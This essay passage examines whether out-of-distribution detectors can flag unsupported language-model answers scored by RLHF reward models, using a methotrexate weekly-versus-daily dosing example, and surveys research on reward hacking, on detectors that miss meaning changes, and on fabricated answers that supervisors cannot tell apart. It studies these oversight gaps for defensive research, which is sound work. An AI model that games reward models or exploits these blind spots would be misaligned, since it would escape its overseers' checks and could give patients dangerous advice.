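# Surface novelty and semantic novelty in detecting unsupported language-model answers

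## What raters have judged, and two ways an answer can be new

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting how much people would approve of the answer. Developers fit it to preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write, so almost every score is an extrapolation. Where the extrapolation is wrong, training can raise scores without improving the answers' quality, which researchers call reward hacking.

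One proposed safeguard is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unlikely an input is to come from the training distribution and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Used alongside a reward model, it would flag unsupported answers. An answer is supported if the reward model's score for it rests on raters' judgements of answers that are similar in the respects that matter, and unsupported otherwise. But an answer can differ from the rated ones in its wording or in what it tells the reader to do, and a detector that detects new wording may miss a new instruction.

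### From comparisons to a score

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe building a public preference dataset at NVIDIA. They took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, generated two answers to each with different language models, and gave every pair to three to five independent raters. Raters compared the answers on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model. More than 6,400 people took part, producing 40,476 comparisons.

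The team also removed prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content before rating. After rating, it dropped comparisons in which even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. Both steps are sensible ways to get clean data, but they leave gaps in the range of answers the data covers, where a reward model has to generalize from other examples.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits the ranking of sports teams as well. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

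P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and e^−1.5 is about 0.22, so the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.22, or 0.82. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form that *RewardUQ* (2026) gives, it minimises the average of −log P over those choices. If the rater chose A, this pair adds a penalty of 0.20. If the rater chose B, it adds 1.70, and training changes the network more.

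The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.82. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. A score of 2.0 does not mean that an answer is good, or that anyone has looked at a similar one.

Training recipes have changed a lot since reward models became standard. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Later recipes add many more stages, and much of the reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Reward models fitted to preferences are still used where no such check exists. For example, the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek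 R1 uses them in the last stage to handle general requests.

### Why every answer gets a score

An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with one other answer, once, whereas a team in a sports league plays enough matches for an analyst to estimate its strength from its own record. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference data with a public arena that ranks chatbots, where 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A thousand answers compared in pairs yield 500 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each of N answers takes on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 7,000 for a thousand answers if one ignores constants.

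The score therefore has to come from features that answers share, usually an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts that a model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The reward model learns a function from embeddings to scores. This function gives a score to every possible embedding, even if no rated answer has an embedding near it.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models read text, and each model had between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them, including fragments of computer code, emoji and whitespace. One model gave "felicity" 4.47 and "pathologist" −9.25.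 Raters are very unlikely to have judged either word as an answer to that question.

### The proposal to flag unfamiliar answers

The worry is older than today's chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the outputs of common neural networks continue in straight lines far from the training data, so the estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. They also reproduced a result from Atari games in which an agent was trained against a frozen reward model, and the model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

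The agenda acknowledged that it had no principled solution for inputs unlike the training data. As a fallback, it suggested detecting such inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data to cover all the relevant cases. It also suggested that an agent could act more cautiously when the reward model is uncertain, but conceded that the uncertainty estimates of the time were too poor to handle unfamiliar inputs reliably. Deferring to a human operator assumes that the operator can judge the flagged case.

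### Measuring distance and error

A detector needs a measure of unfamiliarity, and most such measures start from embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, which counts as very similar. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. A simple detector takes the average embedding of the training data and scores each new answer by one minus its cosine similarity to that average. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking, measures novelty this way inside a reward model.

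Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of a data cloud, measured in units of the cloud's spread in each direction. For example, a cloud might be centred on (0, 0), with horizontal and vertical coordinates that vary independently and have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) is then one unit from the centre, while (0, 2) is four units away, even though it is closer in ordinary distance. A detector with a threshold of 3 flags (0, 2) and passes (4, 0). A small change of a kind that is rare in the training data can therefore count as more unusual than a large change of a common kind.

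Suppose a detector scores two bad answers at 4.0 and 2.5, and five acceptable ones at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. A threshold of 2.2 catches both bad answers but also flags the acceptable one at 3.0. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that are flagged, is then one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 reduces this rate to zero but misses the bad answer at 2.5.

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the bad answer scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs of a bad answer and an acceptable one, so the AUROC is 0.9. Conventions differ on what counts as positive. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, treats normal items as the positive class,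 so its false positives are abnormal items that the detector classes as normal. In what follows, the positive cases are the answers that need flagging.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical. At a false positive rate of 5%, a service that generates 100,000 acceptable answers a day would send 5,000 of them to human reviewers.

### Once a week or once a day

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, some other autoimmune diseases, and cancer. People with arthritis take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, counted 11 reports of serious toxicity linked to accidental daily dosing in the UK between January 2006 and July 2020 (*Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, 2020).

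Suppose a patient with arthritis asks a chatbot how often to take methotrexate tablets. Suppose also that raters have compared many answers about medicines, written in ordinary prose. Some of these answers correctly say to take methotrexate weekly for arthritis. The raters have never seen an answer that says to take it daily for arthritis, or any medical advice in verse.

An answer has surface novelty if it differs from the rated answers in wording, style, format, language or topic, as an answer in verse does. It has semantic novelty if it differs in what it claims or does to the reader, in a way that should change its rating, as an answer that says "once a day" does. A property that should change an answer's rating is an evaluation-relevant dimension. Accuracy is the one at issue here, and manipulativeness is another. The table shows how a detector that responds to wording treats each combination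 of surface and semantic novelty.

| | Ordinary prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| **Weekly (correct)** | "Take your methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week." Detector: passes. Needs flagging: no. | "One day a week, and always that day, / swallow your tablets, then put them away." Detector: flags. Needs flagging: no. |
| **Daily (dangerous)** | "Take your methotrexate once a day, at the same time each day." Detector: passes. Needs flagging: yes. | "Each day of the week, at the same time of day, / swallow your tablets, then put them away." Detector: flags. Needs flagging: yes. |

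The detector wrongly flags the correct verse and misses the dangerous prose. It flags the dangerous verse only because it is verse, and would miss the overdose if someone rewrote the couplet as a plain sentence. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the false positive rate is 50% and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Chatbots write far more prose than verse, so in practice the detector would miss most of the dangerous answers.

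The dangerous sentence uses familiar words, but its combination of drug, disease and frequency is new. "Once a day" is an ordinary dosing instruction. Even "methotrexate" and "daily" can correctly appear together, since the MHRA notes that some cancer regimens require daily doses, and raters may have approved answers that say so.

Measurements on real embeddings show the same pattern. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared short passages with near-copies that each contained one false fact and with reworded versions that kept the facts. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.9919 for the false near-copies and 0.8269 for the faithful rewrites, so a detector built on those numbers would flag the faithful version first. The embedding model was small, and the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. The added length explains only part of the gap, because the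 false copies were still closer to the originals on average than even the least expanded rewrites. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, varied wording and meaning separately, much as the table does, on a small set of sentences, and also tested a working safeguard meant to catch rewrites that change an instruction. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine similarity at 0.9608, and the safeguard would have fired only below 0.60.

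The table is a simplification, because style can also affect a rating. A rater might reasonably dislike dosing instructions in verse, for example. Which differences should count depends on what the rating is for. Work on text classification makes a similar distinction formally, between background features, which are unrelated to a label, and semantic features, which determine it. A classifier's list of labels settles which features are semantic, but a reward model has no such list, so somebody has to decide.

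### Three reasons a score may be unwarranted

So far the example has assumed that raters never saw the daily answer. Novelty detection directly addresses this case. The reward model has no relevant judgements to draw on, so the answer would be flagged for a person to review, and a pharmacist could judge it in seconds. Adding that judgement to the preference data would then provide support for the next such answer.

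Now suppose that raters did see the daily answer, beside a vaguer one, and preferred it because it was crisp and confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a standing weakness of preference labels, since a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The mistake is plausible here because the MHRA found that errors with methotrexate had arisen at every step of treatment, including prescribing and dispensing, which professionals carry out. A detector now has no basis for flagging the daily answer, because it closely resembles something in the training data that raters liked.

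The Bradley-Terry model does not correct the mistake either. According to Sun and colleagues, the model assumes that each rater adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases varies randomly around zero. Individual biases then cancel out over many ratings, but an error that most raters share does not, and the fitted model includes it in the answer's estimated value.

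Raters cannot perceive some differences at all. If both answers say "once a week", but one takes the number of tablets from a hospital record that the rater cannot open, they look equally sound. Leike and colleagues list harder cases, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the delayed effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. A detector might happen to flag such an answer, but the person who receives it could judge it no better than the original raters could. For such tasks, the 2018 agenda instead proposed giving evaluators help from other AI systems trained on easier tasks.

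### Missing data and noisy ratings

Raters also disagree, and a reward model's predicted probability alone may not show whether its uncertainty comes from their disagreement or from a lack of data. Suppose the model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred. Its training data may include thousands of such pairs on which people split evenly, as they might over a long answer and a short one, or it may include nothing similar. Uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty, and more relevant data would reduce it. Noise in the ratings would remain however many people took part.

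One way to tell them apart is to train several reward models from different random starting points and compare their predictions. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard decomposition, in which the total variance of a rater's choice is the variance between the models' predictions plus the average variance within them, where a prediction p has variance p(1 − p). If every model predicts 0.5, the variance between them is 0 and the variance within them is 0.25, so all of the uncertainty is noise. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from disagreement between the models, which more ratings could remove.

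Noise of this kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets and found that raters diverged on more than 30% of examples, mostly over things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. A detector that treated every disagreement among raters as a sign of unfamiliarity would therefore send people many questions of taste, which further ratings cannot settle.

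Low epistemic uncertainty means only that the data determine the prediction. If a thousand raters had approved of daily methotrexate for arthritis, every model in the group would predict approval, and the variance between their predictions would be close to zero.

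## Mathematical results on whether "out of distribution" has a definite meaning for text

Taken literally, an OOD detector checks whether an answer came from the distribution P that produced the rated answers. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) formulates this as a statistical test. The detector computes a number from a single new sample. If the number falls below a threshold, the detector rejects the hypothesis that the sample came from P in favour of the hypothesis that it came from some other distribution Q.

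An answer's origin is a poor guide to whether it is supported. If the models that wrote the rated answers recommend daily methotrexate for arthritis once in every million answers, that advice is in distribution by the literal definition. But a dataset of 80,000 answers has a 92% chance of containing no example of it, so raters have probably never judged it. Conversely, a pharmacist might type a sentence identical to one that raters approved. That sentence is literally out of distribution because it comes from a different source, but the raters' judgement still fully applies to it.

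### What a single answer can reveal

Nearly every long answer is a string that nobody has written before. If a writer has just two acceptable choices at each of 100 points in an answer, there are 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. A detector that flagged every string missing from the rated data would flag almost everything, including correct weekly advice that differs from a rated answer by one word.

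Flagging improbable strings does not work either. The LessWrong post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* describes a gaming place where everyone cheats with dice that land on six 58% of the time. If the other five faces are equally likely, the most probable sequence of twelve rolls is twelve sixes (about 0.0015). The sequence 624646662443 is about 750,000 times less probable, but it is the run of sixes that would make other players suspicious. The players are in effect grouping sequences by their number of sixes. Exactly five sixes, as in the mixed sequence, come up in about 12% of sets of twelve rolls, and twelve sixes in only 0.15%. The post's author noted in the comments that somebody has to build such a grouping into an outlier detector, or the system has to learn it.

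Information theory formalizes the players' instinct as the typical set. This set contains the sequences whose log-probability is close to the average, so it excludes the run of sixes. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that this choice is arbitrary. The usual argument for the typical set is that it is small and still holds nearly all of the probability, but replacing any ordinary sequence in it with the run of sixes would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable.

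Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue more generally that data from P alone cannot show which detector is best at catching novel cases. A detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts a region that holds 95% of the probability of acceptable cases, and infinitely many regions do. For a measurement that follows the standard bell curve, the region could be everything from −1.96 to 1.96, everything above −1.64, or everything except a thin strip between −0.063 and 0.063, where the curve is highest. These three detectors have the same false positive rate but catch different novel cases.

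### Describing the same data differently

The usual choice is to flag the lowest-density regions. Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume in higher dimensions, so it depends on how one measures length. Le Lan and Dinh show how much this dependence matters.

Let x be a measurement between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point 0.1 has density 0.2 and the point 0.9 has density 1.8, so 0.1 looks like the more unusual value. Now record the same measurement as z = x^4. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x by taking the fourth root. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which z changes with x, which is 4x³:

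new density = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

The point x = 0.1 now has a density of 50, and the point x = 0.9 has a density of about 0.62, so their ranking has reversed. A detector that flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density would flag values of x below 0.22 under the first description and above 0.97 under the second. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so it does not rank the points.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible re-description of the data whose density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, a re-description can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that, given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it was encoded, just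 as a photograph of a cat still shows a cat in a different file format. Methods based on density violate this principle even when they use the true density.

The same issue affects embeddings. Stretching or rotating the axes does not change Mahalanobis distance, because the measured spread changes along with the distances, but bending them, as x^4 does, changes it. Two embedding models can therefore encode the same information about a text and still give different measures of how unusual it is. According to Le Lan and Dinh, the problem can persist even if a representation keeps only the relevant information and gives each meaningful property its own axis. Removing style from an embedding therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

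The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still work well with a particular embedding. The proof uses re-descriptions designed for the purpose, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with inputs in this way. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also point out that a case with zero density under P has zero density under every description, so re-description cannot hide cases that P rules out entirely. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest random noise in the data makes every density positive. Their answer seems stronger for text, because language models give every string some positive probability, and it is hard to name a grammatical sentence that the rated distribution could never produce.

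### Where the choice enters for text

A string has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling strings leaves their probabilities unchanged. If a sentence appears once in a million answers, its encrypted version appears just as often when all the answers are encrypted the same way. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data such as text.

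The problem returns when a detector converts strings into embeddings, which are continuous. It also returns when a detector uses probabilities instead. Almost every exact string is new, so such a detector has to pool strings that someone has decided to count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh mention splitting text into tokens, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and choosing a language as arbitrary decisions that change the resulting probabilities.

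In an imaginary set of 1,000 rated answers about medicines, 300 tell the patient to take something once a day. Twenty of the 1,000 concern methotrexate: 15 say to take it once a week for arthritis, and 5 say to take it once a day for cancer. A chatbot then tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate once a day. The rated answers that match this one make up 30% of the set if we compare only the instruction, 0.5% if we compare drug and instruction, and none of it if we also compare disease.

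All of these descriptions of the same data are accurate. The last one gives the verdict the patient needs, but the reason to prefer it comes from pharmacology, not the frequencies. Always choosing the finest available grouping would not work either, because a grouping that included the exact wording would make most correct answers novel too.

### Choosing which alternatives matter

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing the density under P with the density under a second, background distribution. Re-describing the data multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels out of their ratio. With a background spread evenly over x, the ratios at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 and 1.8. After the change to z = x^4, they are 50/250 and 0.617/0.343, which are again 0.2 and 1.8. However, somebody has to specify the background, which amounts to guessing how the unwanted cases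 are distributed.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. If a detector gives different samples the same score, there is always a distribution Q, different from P, against which it does no better than chance, even if it was built with perfect knowledge of P. In their example, P is a round, two-dimensional bell curve. They build Q by drawing points from P and flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This leaves half of the plane empty, so Q is very different from P. But flipping a sign does not change a point's distance from the centre, so a density-based detector's scores have the same distribution under Q as under P, and its AUROC is 0.5. Likewise, a detector whose score ignores dosing frequency does no better than chance against a source of answers that replaces "weekly" with "daily".

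The table shows how the background affects the medical example, assuming that 1% of rated answers are in verse, 0.1% give the wrong dosing frequency, and the two are independent. It gives the ratio of an answer's probability in the rated data to its probability under each of two backgrounds. The detector should flag answers with a low ratio.

| Background | Correct dose in verse | Wrong dose in prose |
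|---|---|---|
| Half of the doses are wrong; styles as in the rated data | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| Half of the answers are in verse; doses as in the rated data | 0.02 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the first detector flags the wrong dose and passes the verse, while the second flags the verse and passes the wrong dose, even though both use the exact distribution of rated answers. By a classical theorem of statistics, the ratio gives the best possible test if the background is correct, but the correct background cannot be determined from the rated answers. One way to supply the missing information is to train the detector on examples of unwanted answers.

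Even with suitable assumptions, small errors in estimating P can make outsiders seem more probable than genuine data. Researchers found that image models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to estimation error and calculate how little error it takes. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million items, and a model wrongly moves 1% of it to 10,000 outsiders that should have none. Each outsider then gets a probability of 0.000001, while each genuine item gets 0.00000099. Every outsider ranks above every genuine item, although the model's average log-probability on genuine data has fallen only from −13.82 to −13.83. By the same reasoning, a language model can write excellent answers and still assign misleading probabilities to answers unlike its training data.

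Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, attribute part of the problem to the term itself. They criticise the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution counts, and distinguish four types of out-of-distribution (OOD) data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people will make progress in limited cases and believe that it holds for OOD data in general. For instance, rewriting rated answers in verse naturally counts as a transformation, and a detector's success at spotting verse is no evidence that it can spot wrong doses. Farquhar and Gal provide a template for researchers to state which shifts their work covers.

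### When a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Even when the alternatives are specified, a detector may not be able to learn to recognise them without examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that trains only on familiar data and is tested on a mixture of familiar and novel data. It defines detection as learnable if, as the training data grows, the detector's error on the mixture approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

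They find a necessary condition for this. If a share α of the test cases is novel, then

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar data + α × lowest error on novel data

In other words, one detector must be able to achieve the lowest possible error on both kinds of data at once. The condition can fail when the two distributions overlap. Suppose a detector reads answers without their prompts. The sentence "Take your methotrexate once a day" might make up 10% of the rated answers (the familiar data), where it was advice for cancer patients, and 40% of the unwanted answers (the novel data), where it was advice for arthritis patients. A detector that passes everything makes no errors on familiar data, and one that flags everything makes none on novel data, so the right-hand side is zero. But every detector must either pass this sentence or flag it. If half of the test cases are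 novel, passing it produces an error of 20% and flagging it produces 5%, so the lowest total error is at least 5% and the condition fails.

The best decision also depends on facts that the rated answers do not contain, such as the share of answers that are unwanted. If that share is only 1%, flagging the sentence produces an error of 9.9% and passing it produces an error of 0.4%, so the detector should now pass it. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable with any non-trivial set of detectors if one allows every possible pair of distributions, including overlapping ones.

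Giving the detector the prompt as well as the answer removes this overlap, because the two patients have different diseases. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can remain unlearnable even if the familiar and novel regions never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where novel cases may lie, arbitrarily close to the examples. A detector that accepts everything in the gaps may miss the novel cases, while one that flags everything there may reject most of the familiar cases that were not among its examples. If half of the test cases are novel, no learning method can keep its expected error below 25% for every pair of distributions.

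Detection is much easier if novel cases always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, accept anything inside a ball and flag everything else. No novel case can fall inside a ball, and the balls cover more of the familiar region as examples accumulate. If the familiar region also has a known maximum diameter, one can calculate the number of examples needed in advance. Without that limit, the method still works given enough examples, but no number fixed in advance is enough in every case.

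The number of examples needed may be enormous. Five balls of radius τ can cover the familiar cases if they fill a line of length 10τ, but it takes at least 3.9 billion if they fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. Embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, although real answers presumably occupy only a small part of the space.

More importantly, ordinary embeddings may not separate "weekly" from "daily". In Adeola's comparison, the false near-copies were closer to the originals than the faithful rewrites were, so a ball large enough to include a typical rewrite would also include the typical false copy. If the radius were small enough to exclude the false copy, raters would have to have judged something almost identical to every acceptable answer.

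A representation with a coordinate for the dosing interval would solve the problem, since the two instructions would differ by six days on that coordinate. The theorems do not supply that coordinate, and an embedding trained for another task may lack it. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* (2025) makes the related criticism that detectors built on classifier features wrongly equate distance in those features with being out of distribution.

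Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is learnable without a fixed gap if either distribution's density cannot change too abruptly from one point to the next. In two or more dimensions, it is not enough to assume only that anything between two familiar cases is also familiar. That assumption would also suit medicine poorly, since an answer halfway between two sound dosing schedules may not be sound.

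In principle, text avoids some of these difficulties because there are only finitely many strings of a given length. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for finite sets of inputs if familiar and novel inputs do not overlap and the set of available detectors includes almost every possible rule. One method that works is to accept only strings that appeared in the training data. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens yields more than 10^510 strings of 100 tokens, so this guarantee has no practical value.

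### A gradual boundary

A fixed gap is also hard to reconcile with how gradually instructions can vary. "Every seven days", "every six days" and so on down to "every day" form a series with no obvious point at which a familiar instruction becomes a new one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and nobody can say when it stops being a heap. They propose measuring how far a case has shifted instead of debating whether it counts as out of distribution.

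Their experiments used images. The team sorted a large collection into groups by eight levels of change in content and eight levels of change in style, relative to a classifier's training images. For most of the detectors tested, AUROC was nearly 0.4 higher at the largest change in content than at the smallest. Changes in style had less effect on photographs. However, when the team generated images in drastic styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors appeared to flag the style itself as novel.

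Grading the shift is more informative than reporting a single benchmark score, but it still requires choices. Long and colleagues measured the changes using CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, and another model might order the images differently. The size of a shift also does not determine how much it matters, so a service that sends answers to human reviewers must still choose its own cut-off.

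### Answers that read the same

So far, the difference between a good answer and a bad one has been in the text or the prompt, but sometimes it is in neither. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient, "Your last prescription was for six tablets a week." It may have copied the number from the patient's record or made it up.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves two theorems about such cases. The first concerns a model that responds based only on the question. The paper's example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it does not. The question is the same in both cases, so the model gives each response with the same probability in both. It cannot report the conclusion more than half the time when the study exists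 and also decline more than half the time when it does not, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

The second theorem concerns a supervisor who rewards a model that can consult documents. The supervisor sees only the question and the answer, and has a limited budget for checking facts. If checking the answer would exceed this budget whether it is grounded or fabricated, the supervisor has the same evidence in both cases and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that training on these rewards cannot teach the model to answer when the answer is grounded and decline when it is not.

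This second conclusion follows from their definitions, but the proof treats each update to the model as depending only on the supervisor's observation and the resulting reward. In practice the update also depends on the documents the model received, which may differ between the two cases. A model could also learn from questions the supervisor can check to decline when its documents do not support an answer, and carry that habit over to other questions. Mason and Anand restrict the result to supervision of deployed models, where time is short, and exclude training data that annotators can check at length.

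Despite these objections, any rule that uses only the text must give identical texts the same score, whether it relies on word counts, embeddings of meaning or another language model's assessment of the claims. If one of two identical answers is grounded and the other fabricated, every such rule scores them equally, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Even a perfect measure of semantic novelty would not separate them, because both answers make the same claim and only the patient's record can show whether it is correct. Adding a second reviewer who reads only the first reviewer's report does not help, but adding one who can open the record would.

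The condition that the answers read identically is hard to meet, however. Daily methotrexate for arthritis does not meet it, because the correct answer reads differently and a pharmacist can spot the error at once. Mason and Anand's experiments suggest that fabrications often leave traces in the text. They gave 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions to four language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Answer length alone detected fabrications with an AUROC of 0.63, although no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. The models expressed the most confidence when they were fabricating, so stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. A reviewer who knew this could reverse the signal and get between 0.64 and 0.72.

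Information from outside the text improved on this only modestly. Mason and Anand measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. When 30% of the answers could be checked, choosing them by length raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, and choosing them by entropy raised it to 90.2%. Entropy was misleading for citations, because it was lower for invented references than for real ones. Looking up the cited sources as well raised accuracy to 91.8%.

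### Defining novelty for a purpose

A defender of OOD detection can accept most of these results and argue that a definition need not work for every purpose. Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a monitor by whether it discards a model's incorrect predictions, which another version of the paper calls out-of-model-scope detection. In experiments on popular datasets, they found that good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the one best at catching errors.

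For a reward model, the equivalent purpose is to flag answers whose scores are badly wrong. This resolves several of the difficulties above. Encoding an answer differently does not change whether its score is wrong. Two answers belong in the same group if they deserve the same rating, so if the purpose is to judge accuracy, correct weekly advice in prose can be grouped with the same advice in verse. Costs determine where to set the cutoff along the gradual boundary. If a review costs £1 and each missed bad answer does £1,000 of damage, it is worth reviewing any answer with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad.

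The reply is persuasive, but it has two limitations. First, testing such a detector requires knowing which scores are wrong, and there may be nobody who knows this for answers that raters cannot assess. Second, the reply changes what the detector is meant to detect. A reward model might give a high score to correct advice about a drug that no rater has considered. A detector designed to catch errors should pass this answer because its score is right. But the answer is unsupported, and a hospital that wanted evidence for the scores it relied on would want the detector to flag it.

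Either purpose, stated narrowly enough, can yield a definite rule. For example, the hospital could flag any medication answer whose combination of drug, disease and dosing frequency no qualified rater has judged. In the methotrexate example, this rule would pass the weekly answer and flag the daily one, whether in prose or verse, however close the daily one's embedding was to those of familiar answers. The rule would need software that could reliably extract the three facts. It would not catch an invented number of tablets, which the hospital would have to check against the patient's record.

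## Benchmarks that change wording and substance separately

A text classifier's labels define in advance which differences between texts count as substantive. Researchers can therefore change a text's wording while keeping its label, or introduce a new label while keeping the same kind of text, and test which change a detector detects. Similar benchmarks now exist for reward models, but their builders had to decide for themselves what counts as substance.

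### Background and semantic features

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) assumes that any representation of a text splits into two independent parts, background features and semantic features. Background features have the same distribution whatever the label is, while the distribution of semantic features depends on the label. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, "movie" and "book" are background features, while "best" and "beautifully" are semantic ones. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A semantic shift introduces a class absent from the classifier's training data, as when a customer asks a flight-booking system for a meal voucher.

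They compared two common detectors. One flags texts on which the classifier has low confidence, meaning that the highest probability it assigns to any label is low. The other flags texts with high perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its tokens.

Bayes' rule shows why the two behave differently. If the two parts are also independent within each label, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to

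P × P(semantic | label) × P(label)

The background term is by definition the same for every label, so it cancels when the classifier compares labels, and confidence depends only on the semantic features. Perplexity depends on the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the background and semantic probabilities, so a change in either affects it.

Suppose half of the training reviews are positive, and "superb" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The reviews are about films, so "waiter" appears in only 1% of each group. For a review that contains both words, the positive label gets 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.01, or 0.0004, and the negative label gets 0.0001, so the classifier is 80% confident that the review is positive. For a review with "superb" but not "waiter", the figures are 0.0396 and 0.0099, and confidence is again 80%. But the first combination is 99 times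 rarer, so a detector based on probability would score the two reviews differently.

### What the two detectors caught

To test this on real text, Arora and colleagues trained two small models of about the same size, one to classify text and one to measure perplexity. To create a semantic shift, they trained on the five most common categories of a news dataset and treated articles from the other 36 categories as novel. Using the classifier's confidence to detect the novel articles gave an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity.

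For background shifts, they trained on one dataset and tested on another with much the same task. The table gives four of their twelve pairs. SST-2 contains film reviews, while Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE all test whether one sentence follows from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
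| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.756 | 0.967 | −12.2 |
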